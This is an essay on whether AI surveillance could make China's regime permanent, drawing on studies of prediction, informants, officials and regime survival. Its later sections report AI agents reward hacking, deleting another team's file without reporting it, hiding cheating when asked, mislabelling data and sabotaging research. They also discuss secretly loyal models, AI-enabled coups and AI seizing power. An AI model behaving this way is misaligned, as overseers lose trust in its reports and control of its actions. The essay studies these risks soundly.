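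None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 or tried to predict dissent. They mostly predicted outcomes years ahead. Cantrell and colleagues note that public agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. But a police force has to apply patterns from past years to new events, while these researchers mostly trained and tested their models on data from the same period.

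The Dutch survey, a separate part of the contest, produced the most encouraging result for a state seeking control. It had known outcomes for only 1,382 people, but it had asked them whether and when they intended to have a child. Sivak and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on a measure called F1, which combines the share of births a model identified with the share of its positive predictions that were right. A model using only the answers about intentions scored 0.64, compared with 0.59 for the best model based on the registers. The two groups had different birth rates, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the best survey model still outscored the best register model when both were tested on the same people. Social credit records don't contain honest statements of people's plans, but private messages might.

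### Small errors on easy tasks

A system that read those messages and watched camera footage would also make simple mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent.

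Pictures caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual tasks that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models. These weaknesses matter for any plan to use AI to interpret camera images, though neither test covered the specialised face recognition software that police already use.

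Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so errors on ordinary material should be less common. But a system that interpreted 50 scenes or messages a day for each of a billion people would still make 50 million mistakes a day if it were right 99.9 per cent of the time. Some of these would be easy to fix. If a model answers a question correctly on three tries out of four, the operator can run it several times and take the most common answer. Repetition does not help when the model misreads the same shadow every time, or when the footage does not contain the answer.

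### What a ruler could do with bad forecasts

A ruler who did not care about wrongly accusing people might accept ten million false positives, about 1 per cent of adults. Officials in southern Xinjiang did not need proof to send people to camps, and they sent most of those whom the police platform flagged in one week. A ruler could also choose a milder penalty. Blocking ten million people from trains to the capital for a week before a party congress would keep out nearly all the organisers in the example, and would need only the ticket checks that courts already use against debtors.

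Benson and Goldstein argue that even mistaken predictions would make people fearful in their daily lives, and the example supports them. Someone who organises dissent has a 99 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 1 per cent for someone who stays quiet, so staying quiet is much safer even though 99 per cent of flags are wrong. But the threat of a flag deters dissent only if the test responds to what people choose to do. If it flags them for having relatives abroad or growing up in a particular district, they gain nothing by obeying. Frightened people also hide their opinions, which gives the forecaster worse data.

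Capable AI would make the long list cheaper to check. If officers spent ten hours on each of the 10.1 million flags, the work would take about 56,000 full-time officers for a year, which China could manage without AI. If an AI agent could do each review for five dollars, the whole list would cost about 50 million dollars. The agent could read each flagged person's old messages, question them by phone and compare their explanation with their bank records. Much of this evidence would be new, so the agent would be less likely to repeat the original test's errors.

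This is the strongest reply to the base-rate argument, but it works much better for detection than for prediction. An agent investigating someone who is already planning a strike can find the leaflets or the group chat. There is nothing yet to find on someone who will only become angry next year, when the factory stops paying wages, so the agent would either clear them or leave them on the list because of the traits that put them there.

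Unlike Dutch couples hoping for a child, organisers also change their behaviour to avoid detection. A 2022 New York Times report, carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, described Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old who had petitioned the government for most of his adult life. To reach Beijing, he turned off his phones, paid in cash and bought several train tickets to false destinations. A better program might flag the unused tickets, but it could also flag people who had simply missed their trains, and the next petitioner may use a different tactic.

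### Chips, data and chance

The shortage of chips is the least permanent limit on prediction. It constrained a company in 2024, but China can ease it by buying foreign chips, making its own or running smaller models. Stricter export controls could delay a system that analyzes everyone in depth, but they would do little to stop one that applies Geedge's simpler rules about SIM cards and foreign calls, because those rules need hardly any computing power.

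Missing data is a more serious obstacle, but AI could partly remove it. More records of the usual kind add little, since the best register model in the Dutch contest gained almost nothing from training on more than about 100,000 people. Facts about intentions are much more valuable, and language models can look for them in messages that no police force had the staff to read. The models would still miss what people say face to face in places without microphones and what people keep to themselves.

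Some uncertainty would remain even if the state had every message and an excellent model. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that chance alone would limit a register model with data on everyone's plans to an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.96. Nobody has estimated such a limit for dissent, but it is probably lower, because protests often follow events that the protesters neither planned nor expected.

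In 2021, even a perfect file on the Henan bank depositors could hardly have shown that they would later protest, because the banks had not yet frozen their savings.

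## The officials and workers who run the system

A list of suspects has no effect until someone acts on it. Xinjiang's police platform depended on officials who went from house to house, and Henan's red codes worked because guards at doors turned people away. In the feared scenario, AI does all this work. Knowing who does it now and how well they obey helps in judging whether that could happen.

### Who does the work

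Social credit offices are small. Rongcheng's had only eight people. Suzhou's central credit office had 13 full-time employees, plus branches in the nine districts and cities under it, according to Knight. Jiangsu's provincial steering group planned to meet every six months but met only three times between 2015 and 2020.

These small offices can manage because other people collect the data. One village in Rongcheng kept its points records on paper and used no AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's social credit system isn't as Orwellian as it sounds*. Elsewhere, committee staff reported on their neighbours' rubbish, and subway officers caught people eating on trains. Regulators add names to many blacklists by hand.

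Political surveillance uses far more people. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024) that it depends more on labour and organisation than on technology. He compiled his figures from the yearbooks that most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level governments publish. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimated that China has 9.8 to 15.4 million ordinary informants, or one for every 90 to 140 people, and that most are unpaid. Pei calls the estimate rough, and it excludes informants whom the police recruit directly.

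China has few professional secret police for its population. Pei thinks the police ministry's domestic security branch has about 100,000 agents, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,000 full-time officers for a population almost ninety times smaller than China's. China would need 8.4 million agents to match that ratio.

Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that informants mostly describe local life and warn officials of possible trouble. Only about 3 per cent of what they report is "enemy intelligence", such as what a dissident or a member of the banned Falun Gong movement is doing. According to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10 per cent of the informants run by the police infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 per cent watched places such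 as railway stations and libraries, and half passed on what they heard.

Neighbourhoods also have paid "grid attendants". Each patrols an area of about 1,000 people and uses a phone app to report problems with traffic, sanitation or public order. At that ratio, the country would need 1.4 million of them. Pei says the system works less well in practice than on paper, because attendants cost money and their reports are hard to combine. He still thinks it is more likely to succeed than social credit, which he considers technically harder.

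Close surveillance takes the most labour. Pei estimates that up to 12.7 million people, just under 1 per cent of the population, are on two main watchlists. Local officials and informants check where they are, and around politically sensitive dates a team of five may watch one person. Giving everyone on the lists such a team would take more than 60 million people, about thirty times the number of uniformed police. The state therefore has to choose whom to watch closely, though cheap AI labour could let it watch more people this way.

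Pei probably underrates the technology. He says people can defeat face recognition with a mask or hat and hide a phone with foil, but can't tell which colleague is an informant. Yet police traced masked protesters in late 2022. The yearbooks he draws on also describe staff and meetings much better than software, and he says the details of how the software works are highly classified.

His point about organisation is stronger. A foreign government that buys Chinese cameras does not also get a party with cells in workplaces and power over people's careers, so it would struggle to recruit millions of unpaid informants. If AI could replace that organisation, rulers who never had one might gain the most.

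### Officials with aims of their own

Economists call the difficulty of controlling such a workforce the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a ruler, gives a task to an agent, such as a local official. The agent has their own aims and knows things the principal does not, including whether a reported home visit took place.

Suppose an official can save two hours by faking a day's visits, and the penalty for getting caught is eight hours of unpaid work. If inspectors catch one fake in fifty, the expected penalty is about ten minutes, far less than the time saved. Inspectors would have to catch more than a quarter of the fakes to make honesty the better choice. Harsher penalties would also help, but they give officials more reason to hide their mistakes.

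In *Hobbling Big Brother*, Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021) found this problem in a coastal city they call City Z. In late 2020 they interviewed 23 people there, including six officials who worked on social credit. The central government had picked City Z as a model, so one would expect its scheme to work better than most.

Officials prioritized the least risky tasks. Rating companies was fairly safe, because officials could adapt existing inspection rules. Rating residents had almost no precedent, and one official said that dividing people into levels "will definitely cause protests". That fear had some basis, as Suzhou launched a "Civilisation Code" for residents in September 2020 and withdrew it three days later after a public backlash.

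City Z scored its residents anyway, because the central plan called for it. Everyone started with 550 points, and officials could adjust the total using 189 indicators. Internal data from November 2020 gave this result:

| Rating | Score | Adults | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor or bad | Below 550 | 13,451 | 0.19% |
| Average | 550 to 649 | 8,242 | 0.12% |
| Good | 650 to 749 | 6,892,409 | 99.68% |
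| Excellent | 750 to 849 | 462 | 0.01% |

On these figures, 99.7 per cent of adults had gained at least 100 points, although the residents the researchers met hardly knew the scores existed. Tsai and colleagues suspect that officials "rigged" the system to satisfy their superiors. The distribution of scores supports this suspicion, since scores calculated honestly from income, debts, court records and volunteering would surely have varied more across seven million people. The city had promised high scorers a discount on subway tickets, but anyone with its phone app could already get it.

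Tsai and colleagues also write that City Z had not yet handed out any rewards or penalties. But in one of their interviews, a member of the city's data commission said that police had entered the names of people who "spread rumours" during the pandemic, and that these people lost many points as a result. When they later visited a government office, the clerk saw a warning on the screen and might turn down their application. Perhaps officials neglected the scores except where the police had a use for them.

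The official who asked visiting scholars to explain social credit worked in another city, City W. Tsai and colleagues date that interview to September 2020, a year later than The China Story does. By that later date, the plan the official was supposed to be carrying out had about three months left.

Central agencies also grade cities on their social credit work, so local officials have a reason to produce impressive figures. Chen and Grossklags, who compared scoring systems across Chinese cities, describe the cities as both evaluating others and being evaluated themselves.

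Local discretion does not always protect residents. Meritown's officials punished petitioners, and police in Xinjiang filled arrest quotas with people who had argued with their neighbours. More obedient staff would have spared some of these people but caught others whom a tired official let go.

Pei thinks the Chinese Communist Party controls its security staff better than the Soviet bloc's parties did. The party has special committees at every level of government to oversee the police and coordinate surveillance. But central control can be slow. When protests against Covid lockdowns broke out on a Saturday in November 2022, many officials were off duty, and officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. AI could have spotted the crowds and drafted a response within minutes, but officials would still have needed permission to act unless the leadership had authorised the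 software to act alone.

### The argument that AI could replace them

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper from the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that rulers' need for human help has spread power through society and that AI could end this need. The paper is mainly about how a small group could seize power, but the same reasoning applies to a government that wants to keep it:

1. Rulers need soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse orders or obstruct them.
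2. AI becomes able to do these people's jobs.
3. The ruler replaces them with AI.
4. The AI obeys the ruler personally, even against the law.
5. Nobody remains whose refusal could stop the ruler.

Rulers' dependence on officials and workers is well documented in China. City Z's scoring scheme existed only on paper because the officials who ran it did not want the trouble, though they stalled quietly rather than openly refusing. In Xinjiang, enough officials obeyed to fill the camps, so the need for human staff gave the victims little protection.

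#### Censors and office software

Censorship is the best evidence that AI can take over political work. Ryan and colleagues found that AI already does much of China's online censorship. The internet company Baidu sells a system that scans text, pictures, sound and video, then blocks or holds back anything its models flag as likely to break the rules. Human reviewers handle harder cases, such as satire and coded language, and the company uses their decisions to train the models further. ByteDance and Tencent sell similar tools, so smaller firms do not have to build their own.

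Companies still hire censors. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a strong sense of what is news. The usual pay was only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about 420 to 840 dollars). Many of the jobs also involved reporting the software's mistakes, which helps train the software to replace the workers.

The advertisements show that employers still wanted human judgment in 2025, but not how many posts each censor handled or whether the workforce was shrinking. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and Ryan and colleagues expected reliance on people to decline.

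The party often changes what it forbids, and no person or model, however intelligent, can reliably apply a rule that leaders have not yet settled. But once they settle it, a company can update every copy of its model at once, while thousands of human reviewers need new training.

Government offices have adopted AI quickly, mostly for modest tasks. According to a Chinese think tank cited in Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, 72 provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek's technology by early March 2025, less than two months after the company released its R1 model. Beijing's "AI civil servant" helps businesses register and fill in forms. Shenzhen told residents that professional staff would remain available around the clock alongside its AI.

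#### The limits of October 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the National Development and Reform Commission, encourage government departments to expand their use of AI and suggest 13 tasks for it, including drafting documents, analysing footage from drones and cameras, and finding leads for law enforcement officers. Most of the limits they set would still allow AI to do more than it does now.

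| Limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| AI should have a "supportive" role | The guidelines do not list decisions that only people may make |
| Departments must check what AI produces for the public | Manual review is one method, but checks by other models also count |
| Screens must warn users of the model's limits, and AI output must carry a label | Officials may still follow the output |
| For general uses, departments should adopt only models filed with the internet regulator | They may train special models for tasks such as law enforcement |
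| Counties should normally use a higher government's model and not build their own | Provinces can supply AI to every county |
| Staff must keep secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models | Classified systems may use AI under separate secrecy rules |
| Departments must keep records of use and audit them regularly | The guidelines do not require an outside auditor |

These limits are evidence that the leadership does not yet trust AI to govern alone, but they are weak evidence about the future. The document says that it is a basic reference and that it will be revised as the technology develops. It also encourages experiments with AI agents.

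The rule for counties could let the province control its officials more tightly without replacing any of them. If every county drafts its reports on the province's model, and the province keeps the records, inspectors can see what local officials asked for and what they changed. In the example of the invented home visits, AI that compared each report with phone locations might catch half of the fakes, well above the quarter needed to make cheating not worth the risk.

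For now, AI can replace far more of the people who write reports than of the police and soldiers, whose refusal would matter most in a crisis. A language model can question a suspect by phone, but it cannot search a flat or make an arrest. The armed drones that Amodei forecasts might one day do such work.

### Would AI staff obey and tell the truth?

A ruler who replaced officials with AI would also need to know whether the AI was doing its job. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios.

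OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An agent told to clear a backlog of residents' complaints could similarly close them all without reading them.

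Models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai were among those that cheated most in tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This matters because Chinese ministries are unlikely to run their offices on American models. The difference may not last, since the best scores show that developers can make this kind of cheating rare. But even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, a system that handled a million cases a day would cheat on 8,000 of them, if the test rate carried over to office work.

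The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute treats its figures as minimums because the AI monitor it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

Ordering AI models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises under different instructions. The strictest instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With these, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more. Some of the cheating also shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test's own computers.

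AI therefore has its own principal-agent problem, which is in some ways easier to manage than the human one. A ministry can test an AI agent on a thousand staged cases before giving it real work and can record every step it takes, neither of which is possible with a village official. But copies of one model make the same mistakes and refuse the same orders, whereas officials vary. If a province's model misread an order or refused to carry it out, every county that relied on it would have the same problem at once.

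An agent that fakes a report is cutting corners, not siding with the public against the ruler. But some models do seem to act on their own values. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) summarises experiments in which AI judges knowingly mislabelled data to protect behaviour they endorsed, and another model secretly sabotaged research it objected to. A ruler could retrain an AI that objected to persecution, but would then have to find out whether its values had changed or it had only learned to hide them.

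A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power must trust it, because they cannot easily use people to control it. This could make it much easier for the AI to take power itself. A cautious ruler might therefore keep human police and soldiers as a check on the AI, and so still depend on them. If developers learn to make AI reliably obedient, it would be safer for ordinary users but also more useful to a dictator, who would no longer need people as a check on it.

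### The people who maintain the AI

Some people would be able to change the orders given to even a perfectly obedient AI. Engineers train the model and install updates. Others run the data centres, control the passwords and decide which records the system can access. *AI-enabled coups* warns that insiders could make a model secretly loyal to them, and that this loyalty might be hard to detect and could spread to later models that the first one helped to build.

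Replacing millions of informants and grid attendants with a few thousand technicians would give the ruler far fewer people to pay and watch, but each of them would matter much more. A grid attendant can hide about 300 households by not reporting them, but an engineer with access to the model's instructions could hide anyone in the country, including fellow plotters. Pei already considers regime insiders the only plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule.

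A ruler could require two people to approve every change, or have rival teams inspect each other's work. AI could do some of the checking, but someone would have to maintain that AI too. The party created committees to supervise its secret police, and it would probably need something similar for the engineers.

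## Whether surveillance makes a regime last

A regime is in danger every year from engineers with access to the ruler's AI, ambitious generals, deep recessions and the ruler's own death. To last for centuries, it has to survive all of these many times over, which is much harder than building a good police database.

### From fifty years to a thousand

A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling in any given year would last 50 years on average. If better surveillance cut that risk by a quarter, the average would rise to about 67 years, and if it halved the risk, to 100. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, the regime would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 9,500, almost two hundred times lower than 2 per cent. This model is crude because it assumes a constant risk, while real risks cluster around wars and leaders' deaths. Still, it shows that a surveillance tool can be very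 useful to a dictator without bringing the regime close to lock-in.

The historical record is too short to confirm a yearly risk of losing power as low as 1 in 9,500. The Communist Party has ruled China for 77 years, but a party with a yearly risk of 3.8 per cent would still have had a 1 in 20 chance of lasting that long. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 9,500 with the same confidence would take some 28,000 years of uninterrupted rule, added up across similar regimes. Any claim about permanent rule therefore has to rest on an argument about what brings regimes down.

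### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes ended

In his 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat*, Bryan Caplan defines these regimes by their aims. He writes that governments such as Stalin's and Mao's wanted to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. They killed more than 100 million civilians, and he thinks they could have stayed in power with a small fraction of that brutality. So a ruling party can drop its totalitarian aims and keep power. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy, and the party still governs. A totalitarian regime would be locked in only if its aims survived as well as the party.

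Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and China changed from the top, after their most brutal leaders had died. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of Caplan's account, the new leaders learned from news of freer countries that other systems worked better, which gave them a reason to loosen their own. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan calls the resulting problem the "totalitarian dilemma". A regime that wants its next leaders to stay committed to its ideology should isolate itself from the world. But isolation makes it fall dangerously behind its rivals, so it has to let some of its elite see how those rivals live. Some of these people later inherit power, and they believe in the ideology less than the founders did.

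The account holds only if leaders have a real choice about how harshly to rule, contact with richer and freer countries weakens their belief, and isolation harms a regime more than it can bear. North Korea does not fit the last condition well, because the Kim family has kept power in a closed, poor country. Isolation is therefore bearable, at least for a small state with nuclear weapons and a large neighbour that prefers it to survive.

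Historians also disagree about how the reformers won. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual view that Khrushchev and Deng beat their rivals by offering more attractive policies. He attributes their victories to the three factors named in the title of his book on the two power struggles, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*. If he is right, they won for reasons that had little to do with reform, and a hardliner with the same standing in the army might have won instead. Whether a totalitarian regime survived a succession would then depend partly on chance.

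Loosening can also reverse. In a March 2026 interview for the Kellogg Institute, a research centre at the University of Notre Dame in the US, Minxin Pei argued that China is now closer to totalitarianism than to ordinary authoritarian rule, after a brief period in the 1980s when real political reform seemed possible. China has also become much richer since then, so a Chinese official who visits Europe today probably comes home less demoralised than a Soviet official did in 1980, which weakens the mechanism Caplan relies on.

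Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards a world government, which would leave people no freer country to compare their own with. Surveillance might help with succession. 80,000 Hours suggests that good lie detection could keep everyone but true believers out of important jobs, and a ruler could spend years watching likely heirs for signs of doubt. But this protects the ruler's aims only until the ruler dies, because the heir then controls the surveillance.

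### Keeping a ruler's aims in storage

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove the human heir altogether. 80,000 Hours calls their report the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether a ruler could entrench control this way. The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers save an AI that understands the ruler's aims in detail. Later generations can run it and ask what those aims imply for a case that nobody foresaw, which they cannot do with a written constitution.
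2. Error correction keeps the saved file unchanged.
3. Many AIs with the same aims run the army, the police and the economy. They check one another, and a fresh copy replaces any that drifts.
4. The whole institution has so much economic and military power that nobody inside or outside can remove it.

The storage step is the most secure. Suppose an AI takes up a trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, a program compares all the copies and sets each bit to the value most of them hold. With three copies, about three bits a year would be wrong after this correction. With five, one bit would go wrong every 100,000 years, and with seven, one every 29 billion years. These figures assume that copies fail independently. A saboteur with access to all seven could change them in an afternoon, so protection has to come mainly from the institution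 that guards them.

The other steps need much stronger premises. The AI must really have the aims its makers intended, though developers cannot yet stop agents from faking their work. It must be able to do nearly everything people now do for a state. And someone must first gain overwhelming power, or persuade most of those who hold power to agree. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an institution could last for millions of years if people built it, but they do not claim that anyone will build it.

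Replacing an AI that drifts with a saved copy also creates a problem. A copy saved in 2040 knows nothing about 2240, so someone has to brief it, and whoever writes the briefing can influence its answer. An AI that kept learning would not need the briefing, but its aims might change as it learned. Having several copies check the briefing against old records might work, but nobody has tried anything like it over even a few decades. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed this claim among the weakest parts of his case and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

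If the premises hold, though, the argument refutes the core of Caplan's explanation. An AI successor would not lose faith after contact with the outside world. It could also invent new weapons and medicines at home, so the state could close its borders without falling behind.

*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people overrate drone armies and AI persuasion compared with the ordinary powers of office. It cites Stalin, Mao and arguably Xi Jinping as leaders whom nobody could realistically displace. That is a good reason to expect rulers to stay in power until they die. But Stalin's successors dismantled much of his terror within a few years, and Mao's did the same, so the ordinary powers of office do not explain how a system could outlast its ruler unchanged.

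### Face recognition and local protest

No study has tested AI's effect on a regime's survival, but Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested its effect on unrest. They counted 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China in news reports from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from face recognition companies. The data cover 344 prefectures, the level of government between province and county.

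When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

It is harder to find out whether the software then reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect protests, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like the cause. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which police can't control. They first worked out which weather conditions went with unrest, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Such weather led to more unrest everywhere, but the increase was smaller where police already owned more AI. One standard deviation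 more AI cut the effect by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have led to eight extra incidents in a prefecture would have led to about six.

Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not clearly reduce unrest either, which suggests the result does not simply reflect well-run or modern local governments.

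The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. With the most controls, the standard error implies a range from about 2 to 54 per cent. Censorship could also distort the result if prefectures that bought AI were better at keeping protests out of the news. Censorship is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

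The study has a more basic limit for questions about decades, because it counts incidents per quarter over seven years, in a country whose government never came close to falling. If 25 per cent fewer incidents meant a 25 per cent lower risk of collapse, the regime with a 2 per cent yearly risk would last 17 years longer on average. That assumption is generous, since most local protests do not threaten the party at all. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI "(yet)".

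They also found that companies that won a police contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression seems to have helped Chinese firms move ahead in this industry, because the police were a large customer with a lot of data to share, whereas Caplan assumed that repression makes a state fall behind. Police purchases do not improve jet engines or medicines in the same way, so this probably softens Caplan's dilemma in only a few fields.

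### More arrests, less welfare

A government can prevent protest by arresting opponents, or by spending money on things that everyone wants, such as schools and pensions. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt* that the choice depends on whether the government can tell committed opponents from people who are mildly unhappy. If it cannot, it has to please the mildly unhappy, who are the larger group, so that they do not join the committed opponents. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper. For example, if a county could prevent a protest either by building a clinic for five million yuan or by detaining the ten organisers at a cost of 100,000 yuan each, knowing the organisers' names would save it four million yuan.

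Xu tested this using the Golden Shield Project, in which the police ministry gave local forces population databases, internet monitoring tools and, later, street camera networks. The databases included a list of people to monitor closely. When a petitioner on the list booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

Counties received the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without it. For example, if arrests rose from two to five in counties with new cameras and from two to three in counties without them, Xu would attribute two extra arrests to the cameras. The spending data cover about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007, and the arrest data include 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. Counties that received the system spent more on police and courts and detained more activists than they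 would have without it. They also spent less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer public goods.

The comparison holds only if both groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. Xu checked this with several other methods and got similar results. The arrest data are sparse, with about one and a half known detentions per county in twelve years, and police budgets also pay for fighting crime. But each measure makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

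The effect on the regime's durability is less clear. Early arrests save money and break up groups before they grow. But the mildly unhappy lose the spending that kept them quiet, and there may be more of them after twenty years of worse clinics. Xu concludes that citizens end up worse off, but does not measure whether the government ends up safer. The study could hardly do so, since no county can vote or force the party out.

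### When people hide what they think

To target arrests, a ruler must know who the opponents are, but people who fear punishment hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran used this concealment to explain why almost nobody foresaw the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. Xu calls the resulting ignorance the ruler's information problem.

AI trained on the ruler's data will miss opponents who hide their views. In a hypothetical town, 40 of every 100 residents want the mayor gone but only 4 admit it. A model trained on online posts and past arrests would learn to recognise people like those 4 and classify the other 36 as loyal. More posts of the same kind would not help, because the 36 post the same praise as the mayor's real supporters. The most careful opponents might even praise the mayor more than anyone else and get the highest loyalty ratings.

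Even accurate knowledge of each person's opinion might not be enough to foresee a revolt. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978 in which each of a hundred people will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. That number is zero for the first person, one for the second, two for the third, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, each brings in the next, and all hundred riot. If the second person needed two others instead of one, the first would riot alone. The two crowds have almost identical opinions, so police who knew everyone's opinion could still mistake one crowd for the other.

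The same example shows why early arrests work so well. If police detain the one person who would riot alone, the other 99 stay at home. They are no more loyal than before, however, and if a bank failure or a lost war makes them all a little braver at once, the riot starts even with that person in prison.

Xu's reply to the information problem is that people reveal their real views in their digital lives. Someone who praises the party at work may still send bitter messages to a sister, search for news about a strike or install software to get around censorship. Even someone who can keep up an act fairly easily in public would find it exhausting to do so in every message, purchase and search for years. A language model could read all of this. The reply is strong, especially for the first years, before people know what the state can see.

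People learn from arrests, and Xu concedes that repression based on surveillance may make them hide more in the long run. Xu expects governments to respond by keeping most of this repression quiet and publicising a few cases as a warning. The ruler has to choose between deterrence and accurate data, because secret surveillance, like a secret points scheme, deters nobody, and people who know they are watched hide more.

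The fear that surveillance creates may also wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025), one of the few recent studies to consider effects over time, finds that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as they get used to the monitoring and learn what they can get away with. Capable AI might slow this decline by catching and punishing far more violations, so that people don't learn that breaking rules is safe. But the study concerns routine obedience, and people who no longer worry about a camera at a crossing may still be afraid to organise a strike.

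### Approval that depends on not knowing

Surveys suggest that Chinese citizens approve of social credit. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 people online in 2018, and 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, while about 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was especially high among older, richer and better educated people in cities. Some respondents may have hidden their doubts, as they might from the police. Others may have known little about the system, an explanation that *State surveillance in the digital age* (Turha, Vrhovec and Bernik, 2024) cites from earlier research.

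In an experiment published in 2022, Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested how information about social credit affected support for it among 750 students in three Chinese regions. Students who read that the state could use social credit for repression supported it significantly less. Reading that it helped to maintain social order did not increase support, perhaps because students had already heard that from state media.

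Later work has similar findings. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey with 50 interviews in ten Chinese localities, found that learning about the repressive side of digital control upset people and worsened their attitudes to it. The survey included questions designed to detect respondents who were hiding their views. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two online experiments with more than 2,000 people in total. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance, and some also read about the state's aims, such as monitoring the whole population. Respondents then judged four measures, from cameras in public places to more intrusive ones. They weighed each measure's risks against its benefits rather than accepting or rejecting surveillance as a whole.

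All these studies record people's answers on a single day. A student who disapproves after reading a paragraph may have forgotten the paragraph a month later, and very few people who dislike a policy act on it. Kostka's 80 per cent also dates from before the health codes, so it may not describe opinion in 2026, let alone in 2050. But the experiments do reveal a weakness that could matter over decades. If approval depends on people not knowing how the state uses their data, censorship has to keep working for as long as the surveillance does. The red codes given to bank depositors in Henan showed millions of people how the state can use their data, as the paragraph had shown the students.

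### Four ways a regime can change

Mass protest is only one of the ways in which autocracies change, and it is the only one that a scoring system affects much.

| Route | What scores and blacklists can do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mass protest | Stop known organisers from travelling, and make people fear for their jobs and loans | First-time protesters, and sudden anger that spreads |
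| A split among leaders | Supply embarrassing records about a rival's debts or companies | Rivals who control the police, the army or the records |
| Succession | Almost nothing | Who takes over, and what that person wants |
| Foreign pressure | Keep some critics from leaving the country | War, sanctions, and the example of freer countries |

Even against protest, the advantage surveillance gives a regime may not last, since neither side has kept a technological lead for long. 80,000 Hours points out that mobile phones also make it easier to organise against a totalitarian government, and Ord, a philosopher it quotes, says the same of encrypted messages.

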